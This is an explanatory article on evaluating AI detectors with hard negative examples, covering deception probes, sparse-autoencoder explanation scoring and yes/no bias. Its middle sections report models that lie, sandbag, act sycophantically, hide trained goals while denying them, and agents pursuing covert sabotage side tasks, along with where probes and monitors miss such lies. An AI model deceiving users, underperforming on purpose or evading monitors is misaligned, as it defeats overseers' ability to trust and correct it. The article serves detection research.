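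Including as many honest answers as lies doesn't help much if the two come from visibly different conversations, because a detector could separate them using only the prompts. In one published pair, the truthful chess answer follows a prompt that describes the model as a strong player, and the lie follows a prompt that threatens to shut the model down if it plays too well. In another, only the lie follows a request to get into a boss's email.

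The results fit this explanation. Detectors trained on cases where a model denied an ability involving ASCII art also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model also claims to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case training on "Did you lie?" could not teach it to report that cause. They didn't test which explanation was correct.

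Asking a stronger model worked much better, with Qwen3-235B reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using simple prompts and no fine-tuning. This result is less impressive than it looks when the system prompt openly tells the model to lie, because anyone reading the whole conversation can see the instruction.

### Random changes that look like lies

The study's most useful lesson for test design concerns how to label sycophancy. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again with a hint about the user's opinion. They initially labelled an answer sycophantic if it had moved towards that opinion. But language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can also change by chance.

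Suppose that when a hint about the user's opinion is added to 1,000 questions, 60 answers move towards that opinion and 40 move away from it. The hint can hardly have caused the 40, so random variation probably moved about 40 answers towards the opinion too, leaving only about 20 that are likely to be sycophantic. The original rule would label all 60 as lies, so a perfect detector would appear to catch only a third of them.

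Subtracting the 40 from the 60 estimates how common sycophancy is but doesn't show which 20 answers are sycophantic. Hopkins and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 the correct answer and other background information for each case and had it review the label. About 25% of all labels changed, as did 46% of those in a related setting where the model judges text presented as its own. The gap between the old and new lie rates was largest for these two kinds of sycophancy.

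GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. The researchers compared them with one person's labels on about ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy. They say they find it hard to trust even their best labels. Label errors may therefore account for some of the detectors' apparent failure to generalise, but they don't easily explain why the same methods reached 0.95 on familiar lies.

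### A balanced design

The largest public dataset for training deception probes, released in October 2026, is designed to address several of these problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe its 163,016 conversations, divided into 28 "families", each with its own topic or format. They adopt the first workaround and look for statements the model believes are false rather than for an intention to deceive. They also limit the training data mostly to falsehoods that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so that labels don't depend on guessing what a particular model believes.

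About three-quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. The first answer is either honest or deceptive, and so is the reply to the follow-up. If the question is "Did you answer accurately?", there are four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No |
| Honest | "No" | Yes |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Yes |
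| Deceptive | "No" | No |

The label applies to the final reply. If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that fires on every "Yes" catches half the lies and flags half the honest replies, and so does a probe that fires whenever the conversation contains an earlier lie. To do better, a probe has to combine the first answer with the reply. The last row is a particularly good hard negative because the conversation contains a lie but ends with an honest admission.

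Lies and honest replies are equally common in the whole dataset and in the training data for each family. Balance within families matters because some situations produce far more lies than others. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, where it had a reason to underperform, but in less than about 32% of the sycophancy scenarios. If a dataset contains two equally large families, one with 80% lies and the other with 20%, it is balanced overall, but a detector that recognises only the family can be right 80% of the time by predicting the more common label in each.

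Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for conversation length and the number of messages. Where a family included replies a model had produced naturally, they added replies from other sources so that a probe couldn't use the difference in style as a clue. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with Claude Fable 5's judgements. If these errors are equally common in both classes, even a perfect detector would seem to have a false positive rate of about 0.7%, so the dataset is poorly suited to testing limits on false positive rates much below 1%.

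The conversations remain artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning. Still, the design makes it much harder for a probe to score well by recognising a topic, a tone or a single word.

### The yes-minus-no score

The follow-up question also gives researchers a way to cancel out some of a probe's false alarms. They take a finished conversation, add "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The probe scores both versions, and the contrast score is

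score with "Yes." − score with "No."

The "Yes." score minus the "No." score should be high after a lie, when "Yes." is false and "No." is true, and low after an honest answer. Anything that affects both scores equally cancels out, so if a conversation about spies raises both by 3, the difference stays the same. For questions that a liar would answer "No.", such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the difference is the "No." score minus the "Yes." score.

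The contrast score still needs honest examples to set a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B on a multiple-choice question with a false hint about the answer. In the published example, the model gave the hinted answer and argued for it, and received a contrast score of −0.48. When the hint pointed to the answer the model already preferred, the score was −14.81. Both scores are negative, so a threshold of zero would miss the lie. But the lie scored higher than all 197 honest answers from the same test, so a threshold based on those answers would catch it.

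This test also avoids the problem of random changes, because the researchers kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten runs without the hint. The honest and deceptive answers concern the same question and come with the same kind of hint, so the honest ones are hard negatives.

As with guard models, a threshold chosen on one set of negatives may not suit another. The researchers set a threshold that flagged 5% of 2,500 honest replies from the FIBS data, then applied it to honest answers in the hint test, using only the score for "Yes." Their axial probe is a small neural network that processes several layers and many tokens together. On the larger models, it flagged 0% to 7% of the honest answers and 53% to 97% of the lies. On the two smallest models, it and another of the more complex designs flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers.

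Another of their tests used relatively easy negatives. It covered politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer with false statements, such as why Hong Kong's 2019 local elections mattered. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated above 90 or below 10 on a 100-point scale of falsehood, which excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. This made the labels cleaner, but the results don't show how the probes handle half-truths.

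### Hidden goals

The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Interviewers asked each version about its own goal and about goals that belonged to other versions. A denial was a lie only when the goal was the version's own, so the wording of an answer gave little indication of whether it was honest. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, and they removed that reasoning before running the probe on the conversation.

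The table shows results for the axial probe with the contrast score. The last column shows results for a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "No" and "Yes" when asked whether it was truthful.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Probe recall at 2% false positives | Self-report recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
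| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe has a median AUROC of 0.91, but at a 2% false positive rate it typically misses 60% of the lies. AUROC and recall at that false positive rate also rank the models differently. AUROC is higher on the model that favours itself than on the one that assumes the user is a woman, but recall is much lower. Overall, the probe does only slightly better on these models than the self-report method, which questions the model directly.

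These recall figures may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same honest answers they used to measure false positives. The model that favours itself had only 209 honest answers, so a 2% limit allows four false alarms. Each question could contribute up to eight answers, so one awkward question could determine the threshold.

The failure on mathematics raises the labelling problem again. The researchers suggest that this model may not have "believed" it had the goal in these conversations. When they added an earlier exchange in which the model had answered a mathematics question badly, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This model was also the hardest for another method of reading activations, though that method did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.80. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it should be used sparingly, because no test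 can show that a detector has failed if every missed lie counts as evidence that the model wasn't lying.

The cloud-company model provides firmer evidence because its behaviour changes with one line of its instructions. The model recommends the company in 158 of 159 conversations about graphics processors when that line describes the user as a business customer, but never when it describes the user as a free customer. It denies the goal in both cases. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers. The denials to free customers are excellent negatives because the same model gives the same kind of denial, but there is independent evidence that the goal isn't active.

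### Honest steps by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a collection of office tasks with hidden sabotage. Agents with a side task had different system prompts from honest agents, so a probe might have learned to recognise the prompt. The researchers guarded against this by labelling everything an agent did before starting its side task as negative.

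For Qwen3.5-397B, these early steps made up 5,875 of 16,896 negatives. A probe that flagged every step by an agent with a side task would have a false positive rate of 35% and an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual AUROC is much higher, so the probe must have detected more than the prompt.

Honest agents can also look suspicious. In BashArena, a set of programming and system administration tasks, the same model read or edited the firewall's list of allowed addresses in 428 of 626 honest runs, often because the task required it. The runs were long, and general questions about misaligned actions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task". That worked well, but an operator who doesn't know what form misbehaviour will take may not know which question to ask.

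### Training with few lies and many honest answers

Developers will usually have far more honest examples than confirmed lies, and they could discard most of the honest ones to balance the training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this approach in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for MASK). All test sets were balanced.

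| Data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC with all negatives | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

These are averages over the five best types of probe. The extra negatives help most when positives are very scarce, probably because three spam emails and three ordinary ones differ in many accidental ways. Training on a few hundred more ordinary emails helps the probe learn which of those differences are irrelevant. The linear probes were trained with equal total weight on each class to offset the imbalance.

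The benefit didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of text. When the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra emails raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both scores fell. A probe trained on many honest examples from one source mostly learns the characteristics of that source.

Having a language model write additional positives helped a little. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones did. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

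Imbalance can do more damage when the training examples have no labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods that look for a true-or-false distinction in a model's activations without using labels for which statements are true. Several of these methods make two versions of a question about each claim, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", then subtract each group's average activation from the activations in that group, which is meant to remove the effect of the added word.

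It can remove the truth signal too. In a simplified version, a correct claim followed by "Yes" contributes +1 to the signal and an incorrect one contributes −1. If a share *p* of the claims is correct, the group average is 2*p* − 1. After subtraction, the variance left in the signal is

*p*(2 − 2*p*)² + (1 − *p*)(2*p*)² = 4*p*(1 − *p*).

The formula gives 1 for a balanced set, about 0.04 when 99% of the claims are correct, and 0 when all of them are. As it predicts, two such methods did significantly worse when they learned only from correct solutions to school mathematics problems. But they did as well as usual, or better, when they learned only from incorrect ones, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. The formula can't explain this result because it gives 0 in both cases.

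They also trained the methods on sequences of computer commands that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe that never used the command data for training. It learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. According to a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), results were already poor on balanced data because the methods picked up on features such as answer length.

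## Scoring explanations of model features

A deception probe is meant to detect one property that researchers chose in advance. Other researchers start from a model's activations and try to describe what each part, or feature, responds to. A feature that responded to harmful requests, for example, could be useful in a safety audit, but only if its description was accurate. Descriptions are sometimes too broad, and many scoring methods use too few informative negative examples to reveal this.

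### Features and their explanations

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes it hard to describe. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If *x* is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder calculates

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂,

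where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings *x̂* as close as possible to *x* while keeping most of *f* at zero. Each entry of *f* is a feature. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, an autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are active on any one input. One feature might activate on words such as "integral" and "algebra", and another on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress".

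Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so language models write the explanations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature activates.
2. Show a language model 40 short excerpts that activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, and ask for a brief explanation.
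3. Give the explanation to a second language model and test how well it can predict whether the feature activates on other excerpts.

All 40 excerpts in the second step are positives, so the model that writes the explanation never sees text that leaves the feature inactive. Only the third step can reveal that an explanation is too broad. When Paulo and colleagues used only the positives with the strongest activations, the explanations were often concise but missed weaker cases. Drawing excerpts evenly from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes led to explanations that were too vague to be useful.

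### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 received an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated numbers. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

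Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. It also gives a lot of weight to how strongly a feature activates. Paulo and colleagues argue that whether it activates at all matters more, since a typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of texts. They proposed detection and fuzzing, which treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier.

| Method | Question for the scoring model | Positive example | Negative example |
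|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly does each token activate the feature? | Activating token | Inactive token |
| Detection | Does this excerpt activate the feature? | Activating excerpt | Inactive excerpt |
| Fuzzing | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? | Excerpt with the activating tokens marked | Excerpt with other tokens marked |

The same explanation can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature activates on the word "the" only in legal contracts, and its explanation is "the word 'the'". The explanation does well on fuzzing because the marked tokens in the positives are all "the" and those in the negatives mostly aren't. It does badly on detection because almost every English excerpt contains the word. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that an explanation names the right words but leaves out the context.

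### The "pets" neuron

An older method, common for image models, shows people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron activates on the first three. Four explanations get these scores:

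| Explanation | Images that fit it | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Suppose a neuron activates on three images of pets but not on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three activating images, so only the other images can rule out "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues show that checking whether an explanation fits the strongest activations is the same as measuring recall. This check remains popular partly because nobody has to label the thousands of images that don't activate the neuron. Precision has the opposite weakness, since "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores even though they are too narrow.

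The same mistake occurs with real features. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a neuron that activates at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that an explanation covering every use of "stop" still gets a high simulation score, because the score depends too much on recall.

### Two tests for a score

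Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests of the scores on the "pets" example. Both start with a correct explanation and a list of the inputs that fit it.

- The missing-labels test removes each input from the list with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "dog".
- The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad, such as "animal".

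A useful score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The researchers tried 18 scores on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that perfectly matched a concept. The table shows how often some of these scores fell for real neurons. In top-and-random sampling, half the test items come from the strongest activations and half are random.

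| Score | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Yes |
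| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |

Only the last five scores passed, and some of them are closely related. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do either. It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average from its values. When the researchers added 1 to every activation, which doesn't change what a neuron responds to, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out correct explanations, so they recommend correlation instead.

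Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as the output neuron for an image class, and checked whether each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUROC 0.77 and recall 0.67. F1 did only slightly better than balanced accuracy, probably because most of the incorrect explanations described something else entirely, which is easier to detect than an explanation that is slightly too broad.

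### When balanced accuracy misleads

Balanced accuracy did well in earlier sections because it doesn't change with the mix of positives and negatives. It fails the extra-labels test when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 out of a million texts, or 0.1%, and every explanation below fits all 1,000 of them:

| Texts that fit the explanation | False positives | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
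|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.950 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An explanation that is twice too broad loses only 0.0005 in balanced accuracy, while its F1 drops from 1 to 0.67. Even an explanation that is a hundred times too broad has a balanced accuracy of 0.95. In general, if a feature activates on a share *γ* of texts, doubling the breadth of a perfect explanation lowers balanced accuracy by

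*γ* / (2(1 − *γ*)),

which approaches zero as the feature gets rarer. F1 falls by one third whatever the value of *γ*.

The scores differ because balanced accuracy divides the 1,000 false positives by all 999,000 negatives, so they barely affect it, while F1 compares them with the 1,000 positives. When positives are rare, F1 is much more sensitive to an explanation that is too broad because it leaves out the many easy true negatives. Leaving out true negatives also explains the earlier finding that flagging everything earns a high F1 when positives are common, since there are then too few negatives for false positives to lower F1 much.

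F1 therefore suits rare features tested at their natural frequency, while balanced accuracy suits tests where positives are common. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by reporting precision and recall separately.

### Why sampling from the top makes correlation fail

Simulation scoring rarely samples texts at their natural frequency. If a feature activates on 0.1% of texts, a random sample of 50 will probably contain no activations. Researchers therefore often use top-and-random sampling, which gives them enough positives without scoring many texts but makes false positives very hard to find.

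Suppose a test uses 25 strongly activating texts and 25 random ones. The explanation that is twice as broad as it should be correctly fits all 25 activating texts. It wrongly fits about 0.1% of the others, so there is a 97.5% chance that none of the 25 random texts reveals the mistake and it scores the same as the correct explanation. On the full million texts, its correlation would be 0.71, compared with 1 for the correct explanation. The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues agree closely with this calculation. For neurons active on 0.1% of inputs, the extra labels lowered the correlation in only 2.7% of trials with top-and-random sampling, but in every trial without it.

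F1 loses its advantage in the same way. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests explanations on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones. With that sample, the explanation that covers twice as many texts as it should would have about a 95% chance of producing no false positives and so scoring an F1 of 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each item. In the example with a million texts, each of the 50 positives would stand for 20 texts and each of the 50 negatives for 19,980. The weights make the score reflect the natural mix, but they can't account for false positives that the sample missed. About 95% of the time, the sample would contain no false positives and the corrected F1 would still be 1. If it contained one, F1 would drop to about 0.09, far below the true value of 0.67. Finding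 ten false positives would take about 10,000 random negatives, so it's usually more efficient to look for negatives that are likely to expose a mistake.

### Scores without the explanation

Even a test with enough negatives can go wrong if researchers construct them differently from the positives. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of model features. Each test had about 20 activating excerpts and five inactive ones. The software marks a token in a positive only if its activation is at least 30% of the highest in the excerpt, but the number of tokens it marks in a negative is the average number with any activation in the positives, rounded up. If each positive has one strongly active token and two weakly active ones, each positive gets one mark and each negative gets three.

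Across 1,001 tests of GPT-2 features, positives averaged 1.9 marks and negatives averaged 3.6. Chen wrote simple rules that use these marks but ignore the explanation and the words of the excerpt. The table compares the rules' balanced accuracy with that of the language models that scored the same tests.

| Features | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The number of marks differs from the number on negatives | 0.969 | 0.838 |
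| GPT-2 | The number of marks is below the highest in the test | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 | The middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 | The number of marks differs from the number on negatives | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The first rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in the negatives. The second works without this number, and it also scored higher than the language models on 500 new GPT-2 features, by 0.902 to 0.844. Its lead on Gemma was inconclusive because there were only 27 tests. The third rule works because the software usually centers the excerpt on the strongest activation.

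The data for simulation scoring contained a different clue, the order of the texts. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activation on every token of those five texts, and nowhere else, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used it. But the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without identifying which words activate the neuron.

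The fuzzing scorers seem to have made little use of the number of marks. When Chen rebuilt the negatives with marks copied from positives, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about the level of guessing, but the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. The position of the marks may have influenced another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those excerpts might have been harder, although the gap for Llama was only 4 points.

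The language models' score of 0.838 may therefore be genuine, but it isn't evidence for the explanations on its own, since a rule that ignores them scores higher. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence only if it beats every such rule when the model is given the real explanation, but not when it is given another feature's explanation. This standard is achievable. On excerpts cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given the swapped ones.

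### Whether the rankings are wrong

Researchers often use these scores to compare features or autoencoders, and a clue that raised every score equally wouldn't change the order. Chen tested whether the order changed for 49 features. Jev's ranking on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a correlation of 0.73 with its ranking on randomly cut excerpts, and 0.51 with the ranking from a rule that always predicts activation on the middle token. Chen concludes that the clues have not been shown to make published rankings wrong.

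That is weaker than showing that the rankings are right. The test used one scorer and features from one autoencoder. When Chen added a position clue to half of the features, the test didn't report a harmful effect in any of 200 trials. But the clue barely changed the ranking, so it's unclear whether the test would detect a serious distortion.

Rankings can also be unreliable for other reasons. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the texts, the random choice of activating examples, the wording of the explanations and the model that wrote them. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation scores on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and autoencoder design for less than 7%. When they drew new examples, the ten features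 with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

Detection was the most stable method overall and fuzzing the least reliable. But measuring stability wouldn't reveal the kind of clue Chen found, because a flaw present in every test doesn't make the results vary. A researcher comparing two autoencoders therefore needs both repeated draws and a check against rules that ignore the explanation.

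### Negatives from similar features

The research group EleutherAI describes random negative examples as a weak signal for precision, and the signal gets weaker as features become more specific. Text that activates a similar feature but not the one under test makes a better negative example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes up to 50 such texts for each feature and reports the results separately from those on random negative examples.

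*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives a reason to prefer these negatives. McCann examined 722 features from two language models that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features. In their notes, the experts described some of these as activating mainly in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages.

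A detection test with random negatives can't distinguish between these features. "Plural nouns" might predict very well when any one of them activates, so all 101 could get high scores for the same explanation. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which works as follows:

1. For the feature under test, find the *k* features that most often activate on the same texts.
2. For each of these, collect *m* pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the similar feature.
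3. Ask a language model how likely each text is to activate the feature under test, given its explanation.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher probability.

This method computes AUROC with carefully chosen negatives. If one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in biology, the explanation "plural nouns" fits the algebra and biology texts equally well and scores about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1 for the first feature. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, a researcher needs 32 comparisons per feature, which is far more work than ordinary detection. McCann has not yet tested the method with a language model as the judge.

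A shared label isn't always a mistake. The labels averaged only three words, and the experts weren't trying to make each one unique. More than half of the reused labels covered features from more than one layer, and features in different layers can respond to almost the same texts, so the same explanation may be correct for both. Discrimination scoring partly allows for this, because it compares features only on texts where they behave differently. McCann also suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features with the same label. This takes less work but seems much less useful, since it would penalise accurate labels and anyone could avoid the penalty by rewording them.

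### New texts that should activate the feature

Another way to find difficult negatives is to write them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They then ran the new texts through the original model and measured the share that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. For a feature that seems to respond to watermelons, the new texts might mention a watermelon sorbet or a watermelon-eating contest. If the feature stays inactive on half of them, its sensitivity is 0.5 and "watermelons" is too broad an explanation.

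The method doesn't use a written explanation, so bad wording can't cause a low sensitivity. Such a result means that the feature responds to only part of what its examples appear to have in common. Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 features from a large autoencoder, and 1,347 of them had explanations that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test. Of those, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

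The language model could have caused these failures by writing texts that didn't resemble the examples. To check this, people rated 62 new texts that had failed to activate their features, without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. Poor imitation therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

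The results for individual features are rough, because each depends on only ten texts. If two of the ten activate a feature, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The researchers also excluded about 79% of the features in the original sample because they were rare or often stopped activating when an excerpt was shortened. The 6% figure may not apply to those features.

Across seven autoencoder designs, sensitivity fell on average as the autoencoders got wider. One known cause is that a general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one activates instead. For example, a "mathematics" feature might not activate on algebra because the autoencoder also has an "algebra" feature. A safety monitor based on a feature for harmful requests could therefore miss whole categories of harm that activate other features instead.

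Sensitivity is also one-sided, since a feature that activated on every text would score a perfect 1. Tests that generate texts from a written explanation similarly favour explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation of the "pets" neuron were "dogs", every generated text would be about dogs and would activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated texts and recall on real activating examples, then combining the two in an F1 score. "Dogs" would then lose recall because it misses the cats, and "animals" would lose precision if the language model wrote about a bear.

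## Do language models lean towards yes or no?

Many of the tests described so far depend on a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question. Some models classify replies as refusals or non-refusals, others judge whether an explanation fits a text, and some lie detectors ask a model whether it lied. A model that tends to answer "yes" will score well on a test made only of positives, even if it can't tell positives from negatives.

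Researchers use the term "yes-bias" for at least three different habits.

| Habit | Example | Way to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with any statement | Agreeing that a clause is valid, then agreeing that it is void | Ask about both of two opposite statements |
| Preferring the word "yes" | Answering "yes" more often than "A" when both mean the same thing | Replace "yes" and "no" with letters |
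| Passing faulty work | A judge labels a wrong answer correct | Compare the judge with people on faulty answers |

A model that agrees with everything and a model that merely prefers the word "yes" both say "yes" to two opposite statements. Telling them apart requires lettered answer options instead of "yes" and "no". A lenient judge can also pass faulty work by saying "no", as it will when asked "Does this answer contain an error?"

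People lean towards yes when they answer surveys, a habit called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. One common explanation is that people don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire.

### Survey-style questions

Braun tested whether models trained on human text had picked up the same habit. Five models answered 7,595 questions from nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question came in several wordings, including these four:

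- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the answers "Valid" and "Void".
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agree: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagree: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Here "no" means that the clause is valid.

In English, all five models chose the second option ("void", or its equivalent in other tasks) more often under the yes/no wording than under the neutral one, by 31% to 203%. Under the disagree wording, "no" meant the first option, but four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

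The published counts for English give a more complicated picture when they are set beside the correct answers.

| Model | Second option, neutral | "No", yes/no | "No", agree | "No", disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 51% | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 8% |
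| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 43% |

The neutral wording is a poor baseline, because most of the models chose the first option far too often. When Mistral was asked to label 1,246 contract clauses "Cap" or "Uncapped", it answered "Cap" every time, although half of them set no cap on liability. Some of the increase in "no" answers was therefore an improvement. Under the yes/no wording, accuracy on the English questions rose for four of the five models, including Mistral, which went from 58% to 80%. Three models answered "no" more often than was correct under that wording, and two answered it less often.

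Under the disagree wording, all five models answered "no" less often than they should have. GPT-4o was right on 28% of those questions, far worse than guessing, so it probably often answered as if asked whether it agreed. The experiment shows that wording changes a model's answers a great deal, but it is weak evidence that models generally lean towards "no".

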